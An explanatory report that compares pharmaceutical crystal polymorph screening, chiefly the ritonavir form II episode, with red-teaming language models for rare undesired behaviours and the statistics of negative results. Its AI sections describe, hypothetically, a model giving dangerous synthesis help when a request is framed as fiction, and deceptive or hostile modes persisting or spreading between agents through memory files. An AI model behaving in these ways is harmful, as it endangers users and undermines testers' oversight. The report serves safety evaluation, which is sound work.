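# Crystal polymorph screening and the search for rare undesired behaviours in AI models

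## Crystal forms, model behaviours and three meanings of "absent"

Crystal polymorphism is the ability of a chemical compound to solidify into more than one crystal structure. The structures contain the same molecules but can differ in melting point, hardness and solubility. Solubility matters for a drug because a tablet that barely dissolves may not help the patient. Drug companies therefore look for a compound's crystal forms before they sell it. Occasionally they miss one that turns up in the factory years later, as happened with the HIV drug ritonavir in 1998.

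Developers of AI language models run a similar search. They look for inputs that make a model behave badly, and when they find none, they have to decide how much they can conclude from that. Chemists have faced the same question for decades, and they have a physical theory of why a crystal form can remain undetected. This report builds the comparison between the two searches from two separate literatures. No published work seems to make this comparison, and it doesn't hold in every respect.

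### One molecule, several crystals

In a crystal, molecules repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern, and fairly weak attractions between neighbours hold them there. Cruz-Cabeza, Feeder and Davey (2020), in *Open questions in organic crystal polymorphism*, describe a competition between filling space as tightly as possible and bringing together the parts of the molecules that attract each other most strongly. A molecule of awkward shape can seldom do both to the full, and different compromises give different crystals. Flexible molecules can also twist into different shapes before they pack. Each resulting structure is a polymorph. (Regulators often stretch the word to cover crystals that have taken up water or solvent, and even disordered solids. Here it keeps the narrow meaning.)

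Nobody can tell from a molecule's formula how many polymorphs it will have. Among flat molecules built from three fused rings, anthraquinone has one known form, phenazine has two, anthracene has three and acridine has at least nine.

Free energy decides which form is stable. For each form it is

G = H − TS

where H is the enthalpy (roughly, how strongly the packing binds the molecules), T the absolute temperature and S the entropy, which is higher when the molecules keep more freedom to move. The polymorph with the lowest G at a fixed temperature and pressure is the stable form, and thermodynamics allows only one, as Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein (2015), in *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited*, point out. All the others are metastable. They would lower their free energy by converting, but they may take practically forever to do it; the standard example is diamond, which is metastable with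 respect to graphite. Because T multiplies S, the ranking can also flip with temperature. In Braga, Casali and Grepioni (2022), *The Relevance of Crystal Forms in the Pharmaceutical Field*, the example is the drug bitopertin, whose form A is more stable than form B below about 83 °C and less stable above it.

Two crystal forms of the same compound usually differ in energy by less than 1 kilocalorie per mole (about 4 kilojoules), according to calculations for 446 polymorphic crystals in *Facts and fictions about polymorphism* (Cruz-Cabeza, Reutzel-Edens and Bernstein, 2015). Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes roughly eighty times as much energy.

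Small gaps still affect how well a drug dissolves. A solid stops dissolving when its molecules leave the crystal and return to it at equal rates. At that point, as Manson, Sefcik and Lue (2022), in *Temperature Dependence of Solubility Predicted from Thermodynamic Data*, set out for the amino acid glycine, the solid and the dissolved molecules have the same chemical potential, which is free energy per mole. The chemical potential of dissolved molecules rises with their concentration. A crystal with lower free energy therefore reaches the balance at a lower concentration, and less of it dissolves. For a dilute solution the relation between two forms is

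G(metastable) − G(stable) = RT ln [ c(metastable) / c(stable) ]

where R is the gas constant and c the concentration at which each form stops dissolving. Chemists also run the relation backwards. Firaha, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting crystal form stability under real-world conditions*, took a dozen of their benchmark free-energy differences from measured solubility ratios. At 25 °C, a gap of 1.7 kilojoules per mole makes the metastable form twice as soluble, and a gap of 4 makes it about five times as soluble. Most measured pairs differ by less than a factor of two, so the late arrival of a more stable form need not be a disaster.

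Braga and colleagues describe the antibiotic chloramphenicol palmitate, which works in its metastable form B but is inactive in its stable form A. Form B dissolves better, and in a liquid suspension it slowly recrystallises as form A. A product can be at risk even when it contains no crystals. von Raumer and Hilfiker (2019), in *Solid State and Polymorphism of the Drug Substance*, warn that the drug concentration in a solution made from a metastable form may exceed the solubility of the least soluble form. Such a solution can stay clear until nucleation, when a cluster of molecules happens to form that is large enough to keep growing.

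### What a polymorph screen varies

A polymorph screen is a planned set of crystallisation experiments meant to find a compound's solid forms, and it may include hundreds or thousands of experiments, according to Price, Braun and Reutzel-Edens (2016), in *Can computed crystal energy landscapes help understand pharmaceutical solids?* Chemists usually dissolve the compound in many different solvents, then crystallise it by cooling the solution, evaporating the solvent, or adding a liquid in which the compound dissolves poorly. Slow methods tend to favour stable forms, while fast ones tend to trap metastable forms. Chemists also add impurities and polymers, or crystallise the compound under pressure. *One Size Fits All?*, a 2025 paper on testing computer models of polymorphs, calls it practically impossible to cover every method and additive that has ever produced a new form.

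*Polymorphic ROYalty* (Weatherston, Probert and Hall, 2025) reports a screen of ROY, a compound nicknamed for its red, orange and yellow crystals. The researchers tested 32 solvents, each with and without added water, under four oils that control evaporation and with no oil as a control, for a total of 320 conditions. Because nucleation is random, they had a robot set up four or five tiny droplets for each condition, 1,536 in all. The two most common forms grew in 404 and 369 droplets. A new form, the fourteenth known for ROY, grew in only one droplet, and the other four droplets of the same mixture did not produce it.

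So a screen can miss a form because it never includes the right conditions, or because it includes them and has no luck.

Price and colleagues report that at least half of the molecules in industrial screens are polymorphic, but the figure depends on how thoroughly people search. *Facts and fictions about polymorphism* gives one compound in three for the Cambridge Structural Database (a general archive of crystal structures), at least one in two for 229 screens at the drug companies Roche and Lilly, and perhaps three in four for compounds that chemists screen intensively. The microscopist Walter McCrone suggested in 1962 that the number of known forms grows with the time and money spent on a compound. A compound may therefore have only one known form because few people have studied it.

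### Drawing a response from a model

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y to a query x is the product over its tokens:

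P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An early token can largely determine the rest of a response. A response that opens with an apology will probably become a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" will probably comply. The same query, sent twice to the same model, can therefore produce a refusal one time and compliance the next.

The chance that one draw shows some behaviour is the sum of P(y | x) over all the responses that show it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. If it is one in ten thousand, a tester who sends the query a hundred times has about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour, while a million users who send it once each will see it about a hundred times in total. Jones and colleagues warn that a model may therefore look safe in a small beta test and still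 give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

A behavioural mode, as used here, is a recognisable pattern of behaviour that a model shows on some inputs but not others. For example, a model might refuse to help with a dangerous chemical synthesis when a user asks outright, but explain it when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. A hidden mode is one that has not yet appeared in testing. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Red-teamers, who may be people or other models, vary the wording and language of a request, the role they ask the model to play, the length of the conversation and the tools the model can use. They can miss a mode in the same ways that chemists miss a crystal form, by never trying the right kind of input or by trying it and getting a harmless response.

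That much of the comparison seems sound, but other parts do not carry over. Free energy ranks a compound's polymorphs and determines the direction in which they convert, and no known quantity does this for a model's modes. "Stable form" therefore has no counterpart in AI models, and there is no reason to expect a model's ordinary behaviour to turn into a hidden mode the way form B of chloramphenicol palmitate turns into form A.

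Undesired behaviours are also harder to identify than new crystal forms. X-ray diffraction from a single crystal normally settles whether a form is new, whereas someone has to judge whether a response counts as, say, deceptive. Crystal forms can be hard to classify as well. Price and colleagues describe crystals whose layers stack so irregularly that there is no clear line between separate polymorphs and disorder.

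Red-teamers have an advantage over chemists when they can access a model's token probabilities, because they can then calculate the chance of a particular response without waiting for it to appear. Chemists cannot yet compute nucleation rates from a crystal's structure, so they have no equivalent way to calculate the chance that a particular form will appear.

### Three absence claims

"We found nothing" can support statements of very different strength. The weakest is a non-observation, which reports only that a particular search did not find something. Other groups had put ROY through automated screens before 2025 without finding a new form. Their reports remain true even though the fourteenth form has since appeared, because they made no claim about later experiments. A developer who reports that every response in a beta test was safe is making the same kind of claim.

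A rate claim puts an upper limit on how often something happens under stated conditions. Examples are "fewer than one batch in a thousand from this process contains form II" and "fewer than one in a million responses to ordinary customer queries contains dangerous instructions". The limit may not hold under other conditions. Two of ROY's rarer forms appeared in none of the 768 droplets without added water, but in the 768 droplets with added water, one appeared three times and the other five times. Measuring their rate only in dry solvents would have given zero, which would have been wrong for the wet ones. Similarly, a limit measured on ordinary customer queries may not hold for queries written to get round a refusal.

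The strongest meaning of "absent" is the universal claim that no conditions and no input would produce the thing. A chemist would make this claim by saying that a drug has no form more stable than the one on sale, and a developer by saying that no prompt will get a recipe for nerve gas out of a model. One counterexample refutes the claim, but no number of failed attempts proves it. Bučar and colleagues hold that chemists can never be certain they have found the most stable form and can only establish which of the known forms is most stable.

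Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every token some probability at every step, so every possible response has some probability too. The universal claim is then false if read literally. It has to mean that no input produces the behaviour with more than a negligible probability, which makes it a claim about the behaviour's rate on every possible query.

Which of these a drug maker needs depends on whether the drug is generic or new. For generic drugs, the American regulator asks for something near a rate claim, though it sets no number. FDA's *ANDAs* (2007), a guidance document for generic manufacturers, recommends considering only the polymorphs likely to form during manufacture or storage. It mentions an approved product whose active ingredient has at least twenty forms, only some of which could develop under the actual process conditions. But a generic manufacturer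 usually has other companies' years of production to go by. The company that launches a new drug does not, and it has to worry about the most stable form in particular. Firaha and colleagues cite a suggestion that in about 30% of compounds in late development, the most stable form does not readily crystallise. If that is roughly right, a non-observation is weak support for a launch. The company would like the universal claim, but experiments cannot establish it, so the company needs a rate low enough that it can expect no sighting in all the batches it will ever make and store.

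The kind of claim a model developer needs depends on the harm. If damage adds up case by case, as with invented facts or rude replies, a rate for ordinary traffic is enough, provided the developer multiplies it by the volume. A rate of one in a million means a thousand cases over a billion requests. A rate is not enough when a single success could be a catastrophe and some users are searching for the input that causes it. Nobody in a drug factory is searching for the conditions that spoil a batch, but these users pick the queries with the highest elicitation probability, so an average over everyone else's queries offers little protection. Against them, a developer needs a claim about the worst query anyone will find, which is close to the universal claim. Jones and colleagues partly address this by forecasting from the largest elicitation probabilities they observe, and their forecasts hold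 for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

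## How a stable crystal form can stay unseen for years

When Abbott Laboratories launched the HIV drug ritonavir in 1996, it knew of only one crystal form, although its chemists had looked for others. *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000), the company's own account, dates the molecule's discovery to late 1992 and the application for approval to December 1995, so the chemists had about three years to search.

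Abbott sold ritonavir as Norvir, in a liquid and a capsule, and neither should have contained crystals. Ritonavir crystals hardly dissolve in the gut, so the capsule held the drug already dissolved in a semisolid filling. Polymorphism seemed not to matter for such a product, because dissolved molecules are identical whichever crystal they came from. There was "little scientific rationale for polymorph control" in solutions, according to the proceedings of a 1997 conference on drug regulation. Sun (1998), Abbott's head of antiviral drugs, told patient advocates in *Norvir Community Update* that the company had thought crystals in the capsule "a scientific and chemical impossibility".

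This reasoning did not account for the risk that a clear solution could still crystallise as a less soluble form. The filling was nearly saturated with form I, the known form.

### Ten failures in a row

Abbott tested each batch of capsules for how well the contents dissolved. Lichter (1998), a manufacturing director at the company, said at the same briefing for patient advocates (*Norvir Community Update*) that about 240 batches had been tested without a failure. Then, in late May and early June 1998, ten batches in a row failed. The earlier results had not drifted towards the limit, and Lichter said "there was no early warning". Abbott had to repeat a failed test on day 25, so it could not confirm the problem until the end of June. In a press release of 27 July, Abbott (1998) admitted it had no solution. About 70,000 people were taking ritonavir at the time, most of them as capsules.

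The capsules contained fine needles of a crystal that nobody had seen before, which Abbott named form II. Chemburkar and colleagues compared the two forms at 5 °C in six mixtures of ethanol and water and found that form I was between 3.9 and 5.7 times as soluble. In a mixture of four parts ethanol to one part water, a millilitre held 236 milligrams of form I but 45 of form II. The formula in the previous section gives a free energy gap of 3 to 4 kilojoules per mole for these ratios, which is near the top of the usual range for polymorphs. The formula is not exact for solutions this concentrated.

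Abbott then could not avoid form II. It moved production to a second line, and crystals appeared there too. Engineers refitted that line with new tanks, pipes and air filters, to the standard of an injectable-drug plant, but the first capsules it produced contained crystals. The company began a new plant in Puerto Rico, then abandoned it. Meanwhile, chemists had taken samples of form II into the laboratory to study, and within a few days every lot of ritonavir they made there was form II.

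The bulk drug from Abbott's Italian plant still showed no detectable form II. A team that had been exposed to form II then went to Italy to find out whether the process there had changed, and soon afterwards the plant was producing significant amounts of it. Chemburkar and colleagues leave open whether this was a coincidence, but Lichter thought it inconceivable that the outbreaks were independent. By his account, within five or six weeks form II had reached every place that handled the drug.

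The usual explanation is accidental seeding. A seed is a particle that starts crystallisation of a given form without the usual wait for nucleation, because dissolved molecules can attach to its surface straight away. Seeds can be far too small to see. Bučar and colleagues estimate that the smallest visible speck of a crystal weighs about a millionth of a gram and holds enough molecules for up to ten billion seeds. They also estimate that a person sitting still gives off about a million dust particles a minute. They concede that nobody has directly observed the airborne seeds that chemists blame for such episodes.

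The indirect evidence that seed crystals spread form II of ritonavir is fairly strong. In experiments, one part per million of form II was enough to make a ritonavir solution crystallise as form II. Laboratory chemists also lost the ability to make form I just after samples of form II arrived. A shared cause, such as an altered ingredient that reached both plants, could also have produced the failures in Illinois and Italy at about the same time, but it explains the laboratory's loss of form I less well.

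### The search for a cause

Seeding explains how form II spread, but not how the first crystal formed, since there was no form II for it to grow on. Abbott looked for a change in manufacturing that might have produced it and found only one of any significance, an extra wash with dilute potassium carbonate just before the final rinse with water. At least twelve lots made with the extra wash had gone into capsules that passed their tests, so Chemburkar and colleagues conclude that the wash could not be directly responsible. Twelve lots are weak evidence for that conclusion, because if the wash had produced form II in one lot out of twenty, twelve clean lots in a row would still have happened about half the time. The investigators also plotted the appearance of form II against the drug's potency, impurities, pH and content of disordered solid, and found no correlation with any of them.

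The main suspected trigger for form II is a breakdown product of ritonavir. It forms quickly in the presence of a base, and its molecules have a shape close to that of ritonavir in form II. It is also less soluble than ritonavir, so in a solution that had lost some of its solvent, it could have crystallised first and then acted as a template for form II. John Morris, who worked on ritonavir at Abbott in the 1990s, told Whiteside for a *Chemistry World* podcast that he thinks people still believe this. Potassium carbonate is a base, so the extra wash might have promoted the breakdown, but that is speculation. Lichter doubted in 1998 that anyone would ever know for certain.

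A template would have helped because form II needs ritonavir molecules in an unfavourable shape. The molecule is long and flexible, and its carbamate group is twisted one way in form I and the other way in form II. Wang, Rosbottom and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular, Solid-State and Surface Structures of the Conformational Polymorphic Forms of Ritonavir*, calculated that an isolated molecule is about 8 kilocalories per mole more stable in its form I shape. Form II is still the more stable crystal because it has better hydrogen bonds, the attractions between a hydrogen atom on one molecule and an oxygen or nitrogen atom on another. In form II, every strong hydrogen-bonding group has a partner.

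Magnetic resonance measurements on dissolved ritonavir showed two shapes in a ratio of roughly 99 to 1. If the rare shape is the one in form II, and a cluster needs five molecules that all have it, the odds are 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. That would partly explain the delay. But the measurements could not firmly match the two shapes to the two crystals, and a molecule may change shape as it joins a cluster. Calculations also disagree, and one cited in the same 2021 paper gives the form II shape to 73% of the molecules in acetone and 32% in toluene.

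Slow twisting cannot explain years of delay either. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity*, cite a barrier of 16.6 kilocalories per mole for the twist from the form I shape to the form II shape. By the standard formula for reaction rates, a molecule crosses a barrier that high a few times a second at room temperature.

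Stephen Byrn, a pharmacy professor at Purdue University who advised Abbott, reported in *Norvir Community Update* (Byrn, 1998) that the team repeated the search for form II in a setting free of seeds, starting from form I, and again failed to find it. These chemists knew that form II existed and what it looked like, so their failure suggests that carelessness was not the reason the searches before launch missed it.

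### How Abbott recovered form I

Abbott's chemists first checked whether a solution made from form II kept any trace of its origin. They dissolved form II completely in a closed vessel, added form I seeds and got only form I. But any contamination with form II turned the whole product into form II, even when they had also added form I seeds.

One remedy was to swamp the contamination with form I seeds. The chemists considered using as much as 50%, which would have halved the output, but they needed far fewer seeds once they reversed the order of mixing. They stirred a small quantity of form I crystals into heptane, a liquid in which ritonavir barely dissolves, and slowly ran in a hot, filtered ritonavir solution. Each small addition crystallised on the relatively large amount of form I already present, and the new crystals served as seeds for the next addition. Five grams of seeds were enough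 for a kilogram of ritonavir. The method worked in contaminated rooms and even when the starting material was pure form II.

The choice of solvent also affected how fast form I converted. Chemburkar and colleagues added 1% of form II to form I and stirred the mixture for 21 hours. More than 90% became form II in two parts ethyl acetate to one part heptane, but most stayed form I when the proportions were reversed. The old manufacturing conditions had favoured form II, but form I could still be made. Abbott still brought out a new capsule in 1999 that could accommodate either form. The episode had cost the company about 250 million dollars.

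Chemburkar and colleagues thought that no undiscovered polymorph could be as insoluble as form II, since form II already makes full use of the molecule's hydrogen bonds. Byrn was more careful and said that science could not guarantee there would never be a form III. (A later screen did find another polymorph, but a metastable one.)

### The nucleation barrier

A crystal begins as a small cluster of molecules, and most small clusters fall apart again. Wolf and Vekilov (2026), in *Navigating Classical and Nonclassical Realms of Nucleation and Crystallization*, review the classical theory of why this happens. When a round cluster of radius r forms in a solution, it changes the free energy by

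ΔG(r) = −(4πr³ / 3v) kT ln S + 4πr²γ

Here v is the volume of one molecule in the crystal, k is Boltzmann's constant (the gas constant per molecule) and T is the absolute temperature. S is the supersaturation, the concentration of the solution divided by the solubility of the crystal form in question. γ is the surface energy, the free energy per unit area of the boundary between crystal and solution.

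The term with the minus sign is the free energy that molecules give up by joining the crystal, and it grows with the cluster's volume. The other term is the cost of the surface. A small cluster has a lot of surface for its volume, so at first each added molecule raises the free energy. Beyond the critical radius, 2vγ / (kT ln S), each added molecule lowers it. Putting the critical radius into the formula for ΔG gives the height of the nucleation barrier:

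barrier = 16πγ³v² / (3(kT ln S)²)

A cluster of exactly the critical size is as likely to dissolve as to grow. The nucleation rate is

J = A exp(−barrier / kT)

where J is the number of new crystals per unit of volume and time. The factor A depends on how many molecules are available and how often they attach to a cluster of about the critical size.

The nucleation rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so modest differences in the barrier have enormous effects. An extra 10 kT divides the rate by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a form that would otherwise appear once an hour would appear once in two and a half years. The barrier is proportional to the cube of the surface energy γ, so raising γ by only 10% lifts a 30 kT barrier to about 40 kT.

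Wang and colleagues cooled solutions of ritonavir to 10 °C in vials of about a millilitre and timed the appearance of form I. In several solvents the nucleation rate was around 100 crystals per cubic metre per second, or about one crystal per vial every three hours. If form II had the same A and a barrier 10 kT higher, its first crystal would take about seven years to appear in such a vial. In a vat of one cubic metre, which holds a million times as much, it would take less than four minutes. The larger volumes used in factories may therefore be one reason why new forms turn up during scale-up and production.

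Abbott made about 240 batches of capsules before it saw form II. The barrier in its vessels was therefore probably much higher than in this example, and form II may have been able to start only on a foreign surface. A cluster that forms on a suitable surface has less boundary with the solution, which lowers the barrier. The breakdown product may have provided such a surface. Once a crystal of form II exists, it can shed fragments that already exceed the critical size, so new crystals can grow without a wait. The theory explains why ritonavir had so many clean batches and why every batch failed afterwards.

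### Why the searches found form I

Each polymorph has its own nucleation barrier. The stable form is less soluble, so the same solution is more supersaturated with respect to it, which lowers its barrier. But the stable form often has a higher surface energy, which raises the barrier. The concentration determines which effect is larger.

In a hypothetical pair of forms with equal molecular volumes, the stable form is a quarter as soluble as the metastable one and has a 50% higher surface energy. According to the barrier formula, the two forms have equal barriers when the solution's concentration is about five times the metastable form's solubility. The metastable form has the lower barrier above that concentration, and the stable form has the lower barrier below it. *Nucleation of a stable solid from melt* (2013) describes the same kind of switch in a model with two metastable forms. The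 stable form has the lowest barrier at low supersaturation, but as supersaturation rises, first one metastable form's barrier and then the other's drops below it.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in ritonavir, with form I appearing at higher supersaturations and form II at lower ones. However, they made their solutions by dissolving form II, and the pores of their filter were more than a hundred times wider than a critical cluster. Some of the form II may therefore have grown from undissolved seeds that passed through the filter.

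If the pattern is right, it helps to explain why form II appeared in the capsules but not in the screens. Screens often use highly supersaturated solutions. These favoured form I, which then used up the dissolved drug. The capsule filling was almost exactly saturated with form I, so ln S for form I was close to zero and its nucleation barrier was practically infinite. For form II, S was probably about four to six. Each capsule Abbott made was therefore an unintended long experiment in which form II was the only known form that could crystallise.

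### Ostwald's rule of stages

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed in 1897 that an unstable system first moves to the state nearest its current one, rather than directly to the most stable state. For polymorphs, this rule of stages implies that metastable forms crystallise before the stable one. *Ostwald's Rule of Stages in One-Dimension* (2026) gives the usual justification. A metastable form tends to resemble the liquid or solution more closely than the stable form does, so it has a lower surface energy and therefore a lower nucleation barrier.

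Ostwald's rule is only a tendency. Wolf and Vekilov point out that Ostwald himself said it was not strict. *Limit of validity of Ostwald's rule of stages* (2011) says that the rule has no theoretical foundation and lists exceptions, including amino acids that crystallise without passing through a metastable polymorph.

Even when a metastable form appears first, it may not have nucleated first. *Nucleation and Growth Kinetics in a Polymorphic System* (Cardew, Cruz-Cabeza and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,434 crystallisations of the painkiller tolfenamic acid, whose stable form is white and whose metastable form is yellow. The stable form generally nucleated faster, and most vials produced it. Yet in nearly every experiment the first vial to turn cloudy contained the metastable form, because that form grew to a detectable size in about a third of the time the stable form took.

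Slow growth can also hide a stable form. Cruz-Cabeza and colleagues give the example of theophylline form IV, the drug's most stable polymorph, which is hard to nucleate and grows much more slowly than the common form II. So a screen has no general bias that chemists can simply correct for, but the form a company most needs to know about is often among the slowest to appear.

### Ranitidine and rotigotine

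The ulcer drug ranitidine hydrochloride changed form in this way before ritonavir did. Glaxo had been developing it for nearly four years when a batch made on 15 April 1980 showed an unfamiliar peak in its infrared spectrum. The next four batches contained more and more of a new form, form 2, and soon the same process no longer produced the original form 1. Glaxo was lucky that form 2 was easier to filter and dry and that patients absorbed it equally well. The company patented form 2 and sold it as Zantac.

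The patent led to something close to a controlled test of accidental seeding. When generic manufacturers followed Glaxo's original recipe for form 1, they got form 2 almost every time. Bučar and colleagues note that essentially all of these attempts began with commercial form 2, so seeds were present. In 1993 two chemists at Oxford made the drug from scratch following the same patents and got form 1 in all three runs. Three runs are not many, and the chemists worked for one of Glaxo's witnesses, but the contrast is what accidental seeding would produce. Generic companies later learned to make form 1 reliably by adding large amounts of form 1 seed.

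A more stable form of rotigotine, a drug for Parkinson's disease, stayed unseen for longer. Chemists had known the drug since the 1980s and had seen only one crystal form until 2008, when snow-like crystals of the more stable form appeared in skin patches sold by the manufacturer, UCB. Nobody knows what caused them to form. The drug did not lose its effect, but it became unavailable in the United States until the regulator approved a new formulation in 2012.

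As with ritonavir, the problem arose in a finished product that held the drug in a medium where it could recrystallise. UCB told users to refrigerate the patches, which slowed crystallisation, whereas Abbott told patients to keep liquid ritonavir out of the refrigerator, because cold reduces the drug's solubility and makes crystals more likely. Cooling raises S, which lowers the barrier, but it also slows the movement of molecules, which reduces A. The stronger effect differs from product to product, so a chemist cannot assume that either cold or warm storage is always the harsher test.

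### Persistence and accessibility in a language model

Form II was the more stable crystal of ritonavir, but for years nothing in Abbott's factories is known to have produced it. A model's behavioural mode can similarly have high persistence but low accessibility. Persistence is how strongly the model tends to stay in the mode once a conversation has entered it, and accessibility is how often ordinary inputs lead into it.

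Testers should distinguish how easily a model enters a hidden mode from how long it stays there. Suppose that at each turn of a conversation, a model in its ordinary mode has a chance a of one in 100,000 of entering a hidden mode, and a model in the hidden mode has a chance b of one in 1,000 of returning. In tests of twenty turns, the hidden mode will appear in about one conversation out of 5,000. An agent that runs for many thousands of turns without a reset will spend about 1% of them in the hidden mode, a share given by a / (a + b). If b were half as large, that share would nearly double, but the number of short tests in which the mode appeared would not change.

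Testers can measure persistence directly by writing the opening of a response in the hidden mode, letting the model continue, and counting how many turns pass before it returns to normal. This gives them b but not a, just as a chemist who seeds a solution with form II doesn't learn how long the first crystal would have taken to form without a seed.

In chemistry, the ratio of the forward rate to the backward rate between two states in thermal equilibrium depends only on the difference in their free energy, whatever route the molecules take. Chemists can therefore say that one form is more stable than another before they know anything about how either nucleates.

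One reason to look for something similar in a language model is that its sampling step uses the same formula that physicists use for the probability of a state with a given energy. The model gives each possible token a score. The software then divides the score by a setting called temperature, takes the exponential and scales the results so that they add up to one. One can therefore define the "energy" of a response as minus the logarithm of its probability.

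This energy measures only how accessible a response is. A rarely sampled response has a high energy by definition, so no response could have the combination that made ritonavir dangerous, low energy and rare appearance. The ranking of responses also depends on the whole preceding text, including the query. The order of two crystal forms can change too, but for a pure compound it depends on temperature and pressure, and chemists can map it.

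Free energies also rule out cycles. If form B is more stable than form A, and form C more stable than B, then A cannot be more stable than C. Nothing in the way a model produces text prevents a cycle among its modes. A flattering mode could lead mostly to a deceptive one, the deceptive one to a hostile one, and the hostile one back to flattery, and these modes would then have no order of stability. Training minimises the loss, a measure of the model's errors, but the loss does not rank the modes within a finished model. It ranks different settings of the model's internal numbers, which are fixed by the time red-teamers test the model.

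An undesired behaviour can persist within a conversation without any energy ordering, because the model conditions each token on the text so far, including its own earlier lapses.

Accidental seeding normally has no equivalent between conversations, because a new conversation with a fixed model starts without any trace of the last one. The exception is text that carries over, such as a memory file or notes that one agent leaves for another. This text could start a new conversation in a hidden mode, and the mode could then spread from agent to agent, much as form II spread from plant to plant. A developer who suspects this can delete the files and start again, whereas Abbott had no such simple way to clear form II from its factories.

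## What a run of negative results says about a rate

A search that finds nothing still puts an upper limit on how common the thing can be, provided that its chance of appearing is the same in every trial. The limit is easy to calculate, but that assumption is harder to check. Crystallisation is a good case for examining it because chemists have repeated the same crystallisation many times and timed each one.

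### Waiting for the first crystal

The induction time of a solution is the time between its becoming supersaturated and the first detection of crystals. Chemists often measure it in stirred glass vials that hold about a millilitre. They heat the vials until everything has dissolved, cool them quickly to a fixed temperature and pass light through them until crystals cloud the liquid. Then they repeat the process with the same vials. Sixteen vials and five rounds give 80 measurements under the same conditions.

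They need that many because the results vary so widely. In 120 runs with 4-hydroxyacetophenone, all at the same concentration and temperature, crystals took anywhere from 156 to 4,100 seconds to appear.

A whole vial probably turns cloudy because of one nucleus. A single crystal forms and grows until the stirrer can knock fragments off it, and the fragments fill the vial. Cameras have recorded this single parent crystal in several compounds. The induction time is therefore the wait for one nucleus to form by chance, plus the time the crystal takes to grow.

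Let J be the nucleation rate per unit of volume and time, as before, and V the volume of the solution. In a short interval Δt, the chance that a nucleus forms is JVΔt. To stay clear for a time t, the solution has to get through t/Δt such intervals without one, and the chance of that is (1 − JVΔt) multiplied by itself t/Δt times. As the intervals shrink, this approaches exp(−JVt). Detection lags behind nucleation by the growth time t_g, so the chance that crystals have shown by time t is

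P(t) = 1 − exp(−JV(t − t_g))

for any t later than t_g. The formula has no memory. A vial that has stayed clear for a week is no closer to crystallising than one that started this morning.

For 4-hydroxyacetophenone, the best fit gives J = 865 nuclei per cubic metre per second and a growth time of 263 seconds. In a millilitre, a nucleus therefore takes about 19 minutes to form on average, and growth takes about 4 more. The fit is good, but the fastest vial turned cloudy well before the fitted growth time had passed.

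A crystal form that never appears in small vials may still appear quickly in a large vessel. Suppose a form fails to appear in 80 one-millilitre vials over five hours. Total volume multiplied by time is 1.44 cubic metre seconds, so if growth time is negligible, the chance of seeing nothing is exp(−1.44J), where J is the nucleation rate. That chance drops below 5% only when J exceeds about 2 nuclei per cubic metre per second. A form with J = 1 would appear in none of the 80 vials about a quarter of the time, but in a one-cubic-metre vat its first nucleus would form in about a second on average.

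Even that calculation assumes a constant J, in which case the logarithm of the fraction of vials still clear falls in a straight line over time. Kubota (2023), in *Estimation of primary nucleation rates from nucleation time distribution data*, notes that curved plots are common. Dust is one plausible cause, because crystals tend to start on suspended particles. Filtering a solution of isonicotinamide lengthened its induction times. If some vials contain more effective particles than others, those vials crystallise early and the slow ones remain. Scaling up adds another problem. Chemists who cooled paracetamol solutions in vessels of half a litre to a litre found more scatter in their results than they had expected from the rate measured in small vials.

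### The rule of three

The same reasoning works for separate trials. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of producing an event, the chance of no event at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one event in more than 95% of such searches. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate lies below 3/n. For that, one would also need a view of which rates were plausible before the search began.

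Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more responses, because the upper bound on the rate goes from 3/n to 4.6/n. Establishing a much lower rate requires far more. A developer who reads 3,000 responses and finds them all harmless can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, but would have to read three billion harmless responses to claim that it is below one in a billion.

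The bound also applies only to the kind of query tested. To make the queries realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take past conversations with identifying details removed, keep the opening of each and have an unreleased model write the next response. According to a forum post of the same title, in a study of GPT-5.4 the method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A rate claim based on this method applies to conditions much closer to real use, but the 3/n limit remains. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also point out that such simulations lose resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

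### Abbott's 240 clean batches

By the rule of three, Abbott's 240 or so clean batches of ritonavir capsules put the failure rate below 1.25%. Ten batches then failed in a row. If each batch had independently had a 1.25% chance of failing, the probability of all ten failing would have been 0.0125¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹.

No constant failure rate fits these results, not even one above the bound. If all 250 batches had had the same chance of failing, every arrangement of the ten failures among them would have been equally likely. Only one of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ arrangements puts all ten failures at the end.

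The arithmetic was correct, but the assumption of a constant rate was wrong. A batch had a small chance of failing before the first crystal of form II existed, but once seed crystals were around, failure was almost certain. The 240 clean batches put a bound only on the chance of form II appearing for the first time, and that bound still looks reasonable. If the chance was one in 240 per batch, well under the 1.25% bound, a first appearance around batch 241 would be unremarkable.

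Reading 1.25% as a loss of at most one batch in eighty would have been a mistake, because one failure can cause later ones. Suppose each batch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the first seed, and every batch from then on fails. Over 1,000 batches, the manufacturer should expect to lose about 48. If failures were independent and occurred at the same rate, the expected loss would be a tenth of a batch.

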